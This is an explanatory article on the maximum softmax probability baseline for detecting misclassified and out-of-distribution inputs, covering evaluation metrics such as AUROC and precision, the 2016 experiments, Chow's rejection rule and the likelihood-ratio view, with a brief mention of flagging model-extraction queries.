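# The maximum softmax probability baseline for out-of-distribution detection, and its use to flag suspicious queries

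## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and how detectors are scored

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "favourable" or "unfavourable" for a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they usually give each category a probability. The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a simple first method for detecting inputs that a classifier gets wrong and inputs unlike its training data. Researchers call the second task out-of-distribution detection. People working on the security of commercial models later used MSP to flag customers who may be copying a model.

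### From an input to probabilities

A neural network passes an input through many layers of arithmetic and finishes with one raw number for each class. This number is the logit. It can have any size and either sign, and the class with the largest logit is the classifier's prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the sum. With n classes and logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class i is

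pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

and the MSP is the largest of the pᵢ. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses receives a photograph and computes logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Horse | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| Sum | | 11.21 | 1.00 |

The prediction is "cat" and the MSP is 0.66. Because the exponential grows so fast, modest changes in the logits change the probabilities a lot. If the cat logit rises from 2.0 to 3.0, the MSP rises to 0.84. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute confident mistakes partly to this property. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Softmax therefore depends only on the differences between logits.

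The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes, which don't include "none of these". Given a picture of a teapot, the classifier still divides all its probability among cat, dog and horse, so the MSP is at least one third for any picture.

### What counts as unfamiliar

The missing entry reflects an assumption that developers make when they train a classifier. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls it the closed set assumption. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is built as if no other classes exist. The assumption fails almost as soon as the classifier is deployed. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

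"Source" is a loose term, and for some years the field had no stricter one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD even in the founding papers, so they supplied their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the reference has practically none. Photographs of cars are OOD for a data set of labelled animals, because labelled cars never appear in it. A distribution that overlaps substantially with the reference does not meet this definition, and much of what reaches a deployed model comes from such distributions.

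An input can be unfamiliar because it belongs to a class absent from the training labels (semantic shift) or because it belongs to a known class but looks different from the training examples (covariate shift). In the notation of *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of inputs, but not P(Y | X), the rule that connects an input to its correct label. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs. The two kinds of shift can occur independently. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates this with a driving system. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no such category, while familiar objects at night are a covariate shift, which can also hurt performance.

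Most researchers want a detector to reject semantic shift but not covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because it is still a dog, and a good classifier should recognise it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), takes the same position for ordinary image classification but makes exceptions. In medical imaging, for instance, a cautious system may do better to reject any input that departs from the training data. The question is still open. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shift ranges from harmless corruption to artefacts that ruin the task, with no agreed point at which a model should stop classifying. What counts as OOD therefore depends on the task, so papers can differ on whether to reject the same blurred photograph.

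OOD inputs are also classed as near-OOD if they resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they do not. CIFAR-10, a standard training set, holds small colour pictures in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and truck. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred other classes, as near-OOD, and pictures such as handwritten digits, house numbers and close-ups of textures as far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are generally harder to detect, and some are hard even for people to separate from the training classes. For example, CIFAR-10 has a "truck" class and CIFAR-100 has a "pickup truck" class. For ImageNet, whose usual version has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues abandoned sorting by meaning and called a data set near-OOD if existing detectors did badly on it. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it means that detectors score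 poorly on near-OOD data for ImageNet partly because the data sets were chosen for that reason.

### Models behind an interface

Many companies keep a model on their own servers and sell its outputs. The customer sends an input, called a query, through an application programming interface (API), and the provider runs the model and returns the output without revealing the model's parameters. Customers typically pay per query, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025).

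Some services return a soft label, which is the complete list of probabilities (in the example above, 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for horse). Others return a hard label, which is only the top class ("cat"). Valdenegro-Toro, like much of the machine learning literature, uses these terms for the targets in a training set. Both meanings apply when someone uses one model's answers as training targets for another.

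Doing so without the owner's consent is called model stealing, or model extraction, and the resulting copy is called a clone model. The owner loses query fees. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) also pointed out that a copy may leak information about confidential training data, and that a copy of a spam or fraud filter helps an attacker evade the original. Soft labels reduce the number of queries needed, because each answer carries more information. When Tramèr and colleagues used only hard labels, they needed up to 100 times as many queries. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Withholding the probabilities therefore slows the theft but doesn't stop it, so owners have a reason to examine the queries. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists detecting suspicious queries among the available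 defences, but warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get round it.

### A score and a threshold

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs nearly all have the same form. A scoring function assigns each input a number, and the detector flags the input if that number passes a threshold. With the MSP the suspicious direction is downwards, so the detector flags whatever falls below the threshold. (Some papers put a minus sign in front of the MSP so that a higher score means "more OOD". The result is identical.)

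Take ten invented inputs to the classifier for cats, dogs and horses, in order of their MSP, with a threshold of 0.60.

| Input | MSP | Truth | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 0.38 | OOD | Yes |
| Bicycle | 0.45 | OOD | Yes |
| Cat behind a chair | 0.52 | In-distribution | Yes |
| House number | 0.58 | OOD | Yes |
| Dog from behind | 0.66 | In-distribution | No |
| Wolf | 0.74 | OOD | No |
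| Horse | 0.83 | In-distribution | No |
| Cat | 0.91 | In-distribution | No |
| Dog | 0.96 | In-distribution | No |
| Horse | 0.99 | In-distribution | No |

The OOD inputs count as positives because they are what the detector is meant to find. It flags three of the four, so the true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is 75%. It misses the wolf, as can easily happen with a near-OOD input. It also wrongly flags one of the six in-distribution inputs, the half-hidden cat, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 1/6, or about 17%. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are positive, is three out of four, also 75%.

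All three figures depend on the threshold. Raising it to 0.80 would catch the wolf but also flag the dog from behind. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the AUROC as the probability that a random positive example gets a more suspicious score than a random negative one. The table gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input. The teapot and the bicycle each have a lower MSP than all six in-distribution inputs, the house number than five of them and the wolf than four. So 21 of the 24 pairs are ranked correctly, and the AUROC is 87.5%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation 100%.

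A second common measure, FPR at 95% TPR, is the share of negatives the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch at least 95% of the positives. With OOD as the positive class, there are only four positives here, so the detector has to catch all four. To catch the wolf, at 0.74, it also has to flag two of the six in-distribution inputs, so the FPR at 95% TPR is 33%.

If the in-distribution inputs are the positives instead, the detector's task is to accept normal inputs. Reaching 95% TPR then requires accepting all six, so the threshold must drop to 0.52. This also admits two of the four OOD inputs, the house number and the wolf. The FPR at 95% TPR is now 50%, even though the classifier, the ten inputs and their scores are unchanged. The AUROC stays at 87.5% because, under either labelling, it measures how often an in-distribution input scores higher than an OOD input.

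### Conventions and base rates

Papers in this field use both conventions. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat in-distribution as positive, so their FPR is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as positive, so their FPR is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags. For the plain MSP on CIFAR-10 classifiers, Liang and colleagues report an FPR of 34.7% against one set of outside images, and Hendrycks and colleagues 34.9% as an average over several. Because these figures measure different errors, their closeness is a coincidence and doesn't show that one result replicates the other.

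Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, pointed out this mismatch and found papers that never state which class is positive. They place the 2016 baseline paper among those that treat in-distribution inputs as positive, but Zhang and colleagues cite it as their precedent for treating out-of-distribution inputs as positive. In that paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported results both ways wherever the choice made a difference to their measures.

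They did so because of precision, which depends on how common positives are. In the table four inputs in ten are OOD. Suppose that the same detector, with its TPR of 75% and FPR of 1/6, goes to work on a service where only one input in a hundred is OOD. Among 10,000 inputs there are 100 OOD ones, and it catches 75. It also flags a sixth of the other 9,900, which is 1,650 false alarms. Precision falls from 75% to 75/1,725, or a little over 4%. In general, if π is the share of positives,

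precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The TPR, FPR and AUROC do not reflect this collapse, because each measures positives and negatives separately. Plain accuracy is even more misleading, since a detector that never flags anything would be right 99% of the time on such a service. When the target is rare, such as a thief among thousands of customers, precision determines whether the flags are worth reading.

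The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on the base rate. It summarises precision over all levels of recall, and a detector that guesses at random scores roughly the share of positives in the test set. For the ten inputs, averaging the precision at each point where the detector reaches another positive gives about 85% with OOD as positive, compared with 40% for guessing, and about 93% with in-distribution as positive, compared with 60% for guessing. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without its base rate. Hendrycks and colleagues report using one OOD example for every five in-distribution ones, which is still far more outliers than many real services would see.

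Benchmarks usually score a detector against one outside data set at a time, and a measure such as FPR at 95% TPR may use a different threshold for each. Somebody running a live system has to pick a single threshold before knowing what inputs will arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a single threshold on a CIFAR-10 classifier using ODIN, Liang and colleagues' modified form of the MSP. They set the threshold so that 5% of in-distribution images raised a false alarm. The detector then missed 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet (a set of small everyday pictures), 11% of those from a collection of scenes, and 51% of photographs of house numbers, although its AUROC on the house numbers was 90%.

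## The maximum softmax probability and the experiments that introduced it

The MSP detector adds almost nothing to a classifier that already exists. In the notation of *Igeood* (2022), a later paper on OOD detection that restates the method, s(x) is the MSP of input x, and the detector with threshold δ outputs

S(x; δ) = 1 if s(x) ≤ δ, and 0 if s(x) > δ,

where 1 means "out-of-distribution". Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the exponential of the largest logit gives a form of the MSP that is easier to read:

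MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)).

The sum runs over all the classes except the top one, and each gap is the largest logit minus that class's logit. In the example with cats, dogs and horses, the gaps are 1.0 and 1.9, so the MSP is 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.15) = 0.66. The MSP is high when the largest logit is far above all the others, and low when another logit is close to it or many are moderately close. The lowest possible value is 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred, so a threshold that suits one classifier can't be assumed to suit another.

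To use the score, a developer would do the following:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way and leave it unchanged afterwards.
2. Run it on in-distribution inputs that it did not train on, and record the MSP of each.
3. Choose δ from these values, for instance the value that 5% of them fall below.
4. Compute the MSP of each new input.
5. Flag the input if its MSP is at or below δ. Otherwise accept the predicted class.

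Hendrycks and Gimpel never carry out step 3. They report areas under curves instead of recommending a threshold. The procedure also needs no examples of OOD inputs. This is attractive because, as Liang and colleagues explain, the possible OOD inputs are unlimited, so training a network to recognise them quickly becomes intractable.

### Two tasks and a misleading number

Hendrycks and Gimpel posted a first version of the paper in October 2016 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. They set two tasks. In error prediction, the detector must separate in-distribution test inputs that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. In OOD detection, it must separate in-distribution test inputs from inputs drawn from a different distribution. Both tasks use the same score, because misclassified inputs and OOD inputs both tend to have a lower MSP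 than correctly classified ones.

The paper mainly argues that the MSP can be a bad measure of confidence and still a good detector. It warns about systems that fail silently, such as a medical model that gives a confident diagnosis when it should refer the case to a doctor. As evidence that the MSP can be a bad measure of confidence, it reports that a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, had an average MSP of about 85% on its wrong predictions.

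This figure alone doesn't show that the classifier is overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier, whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, makes some of its mistakes at 85%. *MNIST Softmax Stats*, the notebook with the authors' code and output for an early run, allows a better test. The average MSP over all 10,000 test digits was 99.5%, and a calibrated classifier with that average would make about 47 mistakes. This one made 148, about three times as many, so it was overconfident even on familiar data.

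A threshold, however, uses only the order of the scores. Suppose we replace every MSP in the earlier table of ten inputs with its square root. The teapot rises from 0.38 to 0.62 and the last horse from 0.99 to 0.995. Every score rises, but the order doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 87.5%. Inflated probabilities don't harm a detector as long as the inflation preserves the ranking, and the experiments test whether it does.

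### Predicting errors

The classifiers were small, even for 2016. The MNIST network had three layers of 256 neurons, or about 335,000 parameters. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained wide residual networks, a common design for image recognition at the time. Several of the text classifiers were even simpler. The one for film reviews averaged the vectors representing a review's words and applied a linear rule to the result. We can infer little from the scores below about how well the same method would work on a current network.

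| Classifier | AUROC for predicting errors |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 93% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 87% |
| Film reviews, favourable or unfavourable (IMDB) | 82% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 89% |
| Reuters news stories, 6 subjects | 89% |
| Reuters news stories, 40 subjects | 91% |
| Parts of speech in the Wall Street Journal | 96% |
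| Parts of speech in tweets | 89% |

All of these AUROCs are far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among the image classifiers, the AUROC falls as the error rate rises, from MNIST, where under 2% of digits are misclassified, to CIFAR-100, where a fifth or more of the pictures are. This is unfortunate because an error detector is more useful for a weak classifier than for a strong one.

When mistakes are rare, a detector with a high AUROC still raises many false alarms. In the first version of the paper, the MNIST detector had an AUROC of 98% but an AUPR of only 44% with errors as the positive class. That AUPR was about thirty times the 1.5% expected from guessing, which is the share of digits the classifier misread. But averaged over the levels of recall, the classifier had correctly read more than half of the digits the detector flagged.

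### Detecting outside inputs

The authors took most of their out-of-distribution inputs from data sets that other researchers had built for other purposes.

| Training data | Outside inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96% |
| MNIST | Printed characters (notMNIST) | 85% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% |
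| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| Film reviews | Snippets by professional film critics | 94% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 75% |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 other Reuters subjects | 92% |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other Reuters subjects | 95% |
| Wall Street Journal | Tweets | 80% |
| Wall Street Journal | Weblogs | 61% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel rate such figures on a rough scale that they call debatable: 90% and over is excellent, 80% to 90% good, 70% to 80% fair, and 60% to 70% poor. The image results are good or excellent on this scale. The weakest is for notMNIST, a collection of characters in various typefaces. This may be partly because some of those characters look like digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel used only 15 of the many alphabets in Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, because characters in the others looked like digits, but their code applies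 no such filter to notMNIST.

These comparisons inflate the image scores by using only correctly classified test images as the detector's normal inputs. *MNIST Softmax Stats* prints the result both ways, and for notMNIST the AUROC is 83.7% with correct digits only and 82.9% with all of them. That gap is small, but it could be much larger for CIFAR-100, since the network in the first version misclassified a quarter of the test images. Those images had an average MSP of 63%, below the 69% average of the SUN scenes that the detector was supposed to find. The comparison therefore excludes the normal images most likely to raise a false alarm, which a detector in use cannot do because nobody has yet marked which predictions are right.

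### Why noise is detectable at 91% confidence

In a Gaussian noise image, every pixel is a random number drawn from a bell curve. Such images contain no digits, yet the MNIST classifier gave them an average MSP of 91%, which, taken alone, would suggest that it had recognised something. The detector still reached an AUROC of 90%.

This is because real digits scored even higher. In the notebook's run, the average MSP was 99.8% for correctly read digits and 92% for noise. With an average that close to 100%, fewer than one in twenty correctly read digits can have an MSP below 95%. So a noise image at 93% looks confident to a human reader but ranks below nearly every digit the classifier reads correctly. An MSP has to be judged against the classifier's usual scores, so step 2 of the procedure records the scores of familiar inputs before anyone sets a threshold.

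This success depends on the strength of the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. In a comment in their code, the authors write that the detector would fail if the noise were 100 times as strong, because too much "energy" would enter the network. Very large inputs tend to produce very large logits, with larger gaps between them. If the logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 in the example were multiplied by ten, the MSP would rise from 0.66 to 0.99995, although the logits would keep the same order and proportions. The authors call noise of that strength unrealistic, and it is certainly unlike an MNIST image, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. But the detector would do worse on it than on the weaker noise, even though it is much further from the training data.

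### Reviews, news and tweets

The experiments on text vary more in how far the OOD inputs depart from the training data. For subject classification, the authors withheld some subjects during training and used them as OOD inputs. This isolates semantic shift, because the withheld texts come from the same collection and differ only in subject. The detector did well on the Reuters stories but reached only 75% on newsgroup posts. Here too, some familiar inputs had a lower average MSP than the OOD inputs. In the paper's first version, the average was 53% for misclassified posts on known subjects and 65% for posts on withheld subjects.

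Which task was harder depended on the classifier. The newsgroup classifier's MSP was better for detecting errors (89%) than new subjects (75%), while the film-review classifier's was better for detecting product reviews (95%) than errors (82%).

The snippets by professional critics are still film reviews, and the labels "favourable" and "unfavourable" still apply to them. They differ in form and authorship from the training reviews, which amateurs wrote at full length. This is covariate shift, and many researchers would now want a detector to accept such inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted the snippets as out-of-distribution, so the 94% is a success only by that definition.

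The lowest AUROC in the paper comes from part-of-speech tagging, in which a network labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The authors trained a tagger on the Wall Street Journal and then ran it on tweets and weblogs. The detector's AUROC was 80% on tweets and 61% on weblogs, where the average MSP was 93%. The authors note that the weblogs are close to newswire in style, and their table marks them as unusually near to the training data. The detector also scores single words in context, so if it does not flag an ordinary verb in an ordinary weblog sentence, that counts as a missed OOD input. An AUROC of 61% is poor for telling where a text was published, but it does not show that the tagger was failing on weblogs without warning, because the authors do not report how many of those words it tagged correctly.

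### Speech and the blank symbol

For speech, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to turn recordings into phones, the individual sounds of speech. The recordings came from TIMIT, a standard collection of English sentences read aloud. For the out-of-distribution inputs, they took the same kind of recordings and added noise at 30% volume from airports, restaurants, trains and other places. A person could still hear the speakers clearly, but the network's transcriptions had more than twice as many errors as they did without the noise.

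The MSP needed a change to work here because of how these networks learn. A recording consists of many short frames, and a phone may last for several of them. The training method, connectionist temporal classification, doesn't require anyone to mark where each phone begins and ends. It adds a "blank" symbol to the list of phones, which the network can output in any frame where it does not predict a phone. A network trained this way predicts the blank with high confidence in most frames, and the probability of a phone rises only in brief spikes.

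The effect on the MSP is clear from two invented frames with three phones, A, B and C.

| | Blank | A | B | C | MSP with blank | MSP without blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, clean frame | 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.999 | 0.84 |
| Logits, noisy frame | 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.40 |

With the blank included, both frames have an MSP of nearly 1, and the noisy frame's is slightly higher. This probability belongs to the blank and doesn't show whether the network can tell the phones apart. The authors therefore removed the blank's logit before applying the softmax, so the probabilities covered only phones. In the invented example, the clean frame then scores 0.84 and the noisy one 0.40. In the experiment, the AUROC was between 98% and 100% for all eight kinds of background noise. For recordings of Chinese speech, added in the final version, it was 85%.

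The fix was easy, but it required knowing what the blank was for. The largest probability is informative only if the classes are competing explanations of the input, and the blank is not one because it means "nothing to report."

### The abnormality module

The authors also built a detector to beat their own baseline. They started from a different speech classifier, a plain three-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, which takes eleven consecutive frames and predicts the phone in the middle one. The same background noises barely affected its error rate, which was 29.7% on clean frames and averaged 30.4% on noisy ones. This left little basis for using the MSP to tell noisy frames from clean ones. Its AUROC ranged from 68% for restaurant noise to 94% for babble, and averaged 80% over the eight noises and the Chinese recordings.

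Hendrycks and Gimpel also added an "abnormality module" to the classifier, made up of a decoder and a scorer, to capture what the MSP missed. The decoder reconstructs the input from the activations of a hidden layer. Because it is trained on normal data, its reconstructions should be worse for unusual inputs. The scorer is a small network that takes the reconstruction error and information from inside the classifier, and outputs a number for how normal the input is.

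Training has two stages, which the published code for the MNIST version, *MNIST Abnormality Module*, shows in detail. The first stage trains the classifier and decoder together on ordinary digits, with nine tenths of the weight on classification and one tenth on reconstruction. The second stage freezes both and trains only the scorer. About a third of the scorer's training examples are clean digits, which it should score as normal. The rest are digits that the code has distorted by adding noise, blurring them or rotating them ninety degrees. Zeros receive noise instead of a rotation, presumably because a rotated zero still looks like a zero.

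With the module, the average AUROC on the speech test rose from 80% to 97%. It rose from 68% to 95% for restaurant noise and from 79% to 90% for Chinese speech. On MNIST, the average AUROC over five kinds of out-of-distribution images rose from 93% to 100%. The extra parts did not hurt the classifier, which misclassified 1.46% of digits, compared with 1.48% for the earlier network without them.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the module trained on examples of abnormal inputs and the MSP did not. On MNIST, those examples included noise of about the same strength as the noise in the test. The speech result is more convincing because the module trained on speech mixed with artificial white, pink and brown noise, which differ in how their energy is spread across frequencies, and then detected speech with background noise from airports and restaurants. Unlike the baseline, the module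 still requires the developer to change how the classifier learns and to guess what abnormal inputs will be like.

The MSP detected the noisy recordings almost perfectly with the recurrent network, whose accuracy fell sharply, but missed many of them with the plain network, whose accuracy hardly dropped. The two networks differ in other respects, so the comparison is not a controlled one, but the authors also conclude that the softmax probabilities alone could not reveal the noise because the plain network's accuracy had hardly dropped. The MSP responds to an unfamiliar input to the extent that the input disturbs the classifier's choice between its classes. This is close to the right behaviour for a developer who wants to know when predictions are becoming unreliable, but a defect for one who wants to know when inputs have started to come from a new source.

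### What was old and what was new

Speech engineers had been thresholding the output probabilities of neural networks for about twenty years. In 1997 Williams and Renals, in *Confidence Measures for Hybrid HMM/ANN Speech Recognition*, aimed to reject words and phones that a recogniser had probably got wrong. They attributed low confidence to unclear sound and to words missing from the recogniser's vocabulary. The second cause is a case of semantic shift, though they didn't call it that. A network in their system estimated the probability of each phone in each frame. One of their confidence measures, similar to the MSP, was the average log probability of the chosen phone over its duration. Another was the average entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over many phones and low when one phone dominates.

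They tested these measures on equal numbers of right and wrong hypotheses, so guessing would be wrong half the time. For phones, the average log probability did best, with an error rate of 26% when the recogniser used its dictionary of words and 22% when it did not. For whole words, a measure based on the number of competing word hypotheses did better than the average log probability, with an error rate of 27%.

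A year later, Barker, Williams and Renals (1998), in *Acoustic Confidence Measures for Segmenting Broadcast News*, used average entropy to decide which parts of a radio programme were worth transcribing. They wanted to discard whatever the recogniser could not handle, which included speech over a bad line as well as music. On a half-hour programme, a segment's entropy had a correlation of 0.68 with its rate of wrong words. This rose to 0.80 when they left out frames that the network had labelled as silence, since silence can match the model just as well in a passage without speech. The blank symbol causes much the same problem and has much the same solution. Skipping high-entropy segments could cut computing time by up to 70% without greatly increasing the overall error rate.

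The 2016 paper also considers entropy as an alternative to the MSP. Entropy takes account of all the probabilities. Two inputs with probabilities of (0.66, 0.24, 0.10) and (0.66, 0.34, 0.00) have the same MSP, but the entropy of the first is 0.85 and that of the second is 0.64, because the second gives one class no probability. With two classes, the scores always give the same ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that they usually agreed closely with more classes too. On MNIST errors, for example, the AUROC was 97.8% for both. The first version of the paper reported an exception for CIFAR-100 against Gaussian noise, where a score equivalent to entropy reached 93% and the MSP reached 84%.

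What was new in the paper was mainly a shared way of measuring progress. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate detectors for deep networks. Earlier work on classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data, and the 2016 paper built tests from public data sets that everyone already had. Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so he is partly describing his own work. The survey also notes that the baseline showed p(y | x), the class probabilities an ordinary classifier already provides, can be useful for finding unusual inputs without a model of p(x), the probability of the input itself. Modeling p(x) and flagging improbable inputs is an obvious alternative.

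Hendrycks and Gimpel asked others to test new detectors on several kinds of data, to report AUROC and AUPR, and to state the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy matters because a classifier that is always wrong makes error detection trivial, with a perfect AUPR if errors are the positive class. They also advised against comparing new methods with the numbers in their paper. A researcher should instead compute the MSP and the new score on the same classifier and compare the two. Results can change with the classifier, as they did between versions of their paper. In the first version, a smaller CIFAR-10 network gave Gaussian noise an average MSP of 98%, and the detector's AUROC was 84%. In the final version, with a larger network, the average was 77% and the AUROC was 97%.

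## Why low confidence and unfamiliarity are different things

With noisy speech, the MSP was a good detector when the noise made the classifier less accurate and a weaker one when it did not. A developer looking at an MSP may want to know the chance of error, which is the probability that the predicted label for that input is wrong. They may also want to know about calibration, which is how well confidence matches how often the classifier is right and can only be judged over many inputs. Or they may want to know whether the input is unfamiliar, which depends only on its source.

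Low confidence can easily occur without unfamiliarity, and vice versa. A classifier that ignores the photograph and always gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each is perfectly calibrated on a collection with equal numbers of both. But it is wrong half the time, and because its MSP never changes, the MSP can't distinguish errors from correct answers or unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A classifier trained on photographs may still label a drawing of a dog correctly, even though the drawing is unfamiliar. A classifier for cats and dogs always labels a teapot incorrectly, whatever the MSP. Calibration also holds only for a particular source of inputs, so good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee good calibration on other data.

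Researchers often draw a related distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlapping classes, as when a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when a digit classifier receives a picture of a shirt. Valdenegro-Toro takes the usual view that OOD detection needs accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Many researchers doubt that softmax probabilities can provide them, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a page of published statements expressing this doubt.

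### Chow's rule

For detecting errors, the MSP has a strong justification, which goes back to a rule that Chow published in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining to answer costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. If the true probability of class k for some input is pₖ, answering "k" has an expected cost of 1 − pₖ. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class. If the classifier's outputs equal the true probabilities, that answer costs 1 − MSP, which is also its chance of error. Declining is cheaper when

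1 − MSP > c, or equivalently MSP < 1 − c.

This rule is a threshold on the MSP. It minimizes the expected loss on each input, so no other rule can have a lower expected loss overall. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The classifier should therefore decline the photograph with an MSP of 0.66, because a 34% chance of error gives a higher expected loss than declining.

The same ordering is best for a developer who can pass only a fixed share of inputs, say one in ten, to a human expert. The expert should get the tenth with the lowest MSPs, because swapping any of those for an input with a higher MSP would leave more expected errors among the answers the classifier gives.

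The rule works without exact probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, with c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether a class has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. But the inputs must belong to one of the listed classes and come from the source for which the probabilities are correct.

### The best test for an outside source

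Now suppose that a share π of inputs comes from an outside source. Write p_in(x) for the probability density of input x under the familiar source, which measures how common inputs like x are there, and p_out(x) for its density under the outside source. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from outside is

π p_out(x) / (π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x)).

This depends on x only through the ratio g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x), and it rises with the ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging inputs with a high ratio catches at least as many outside inputs as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. The class probabilities do not appear in the ratio.

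A working classifier usually has to decline likely errors and outside inputs alike. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for doing both. In a simple version, answering an outside input costs 1 and declining it costs nothing. If r(x) is the chance of error on a familiar input, the classifier should decline when

r(x) + (π / (1 − π)) g(x) > c.

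With no outside inputs, π is 0 and this becomes Chow's rule. Suppose c = 0.2, one input in a hundred comes from outside, and a photograph has a true MSP of 0.99. Chow's rule would accept the photograph, but the combined rule declines it if photographs like it are more than about 19 times as common in the outside source as in the familiar one. In a synthetic test by Franc and colleagues, a score based on r alone could not accept 70% of familiar inputs without accepting more than 20% of outside ones. A combination of r and g could, and its error rate on the familiar inputs it accepted was 13.3%, compared with 15.7% for g alone.

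Nobody knows p_out in advance, and without an assumption about it the ratio test is intractable, as *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) notes. Estimating p_in alone and flagging inputs with low density amounts to assuming that outside inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example in which familiar values follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and outside values follow one centred at 2, both with variance 1. The ratio test flags large values and has an AUROC of 92%. Flagging low density under the exactly correct p_in also flags large negative values, which are nearly always familiar, so the AUROC falls to 86%. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend the likelihood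 ratio as the principled method and not just a repair for density estimates.

The MSP can fail even when the classifier has learned its probabilities perfectly. Suppose a classifier is trained only on cats, dogs and horses, and the out-of-distribution inputs are all teapots. One blurred photograph has a 90% chance of showing a teapot, 8% a cat, 1% a dog and 1% a horse. The classifier has no teapot class, so its correct probabilities are those of each animal given that the photograph shows one of the three, which are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another photograph certainly shows one of the three animals, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The MSP is 0.8 for the first photograph and 0.4 for the second, so a threshold between them flags the animal and accepts the probable teapot.

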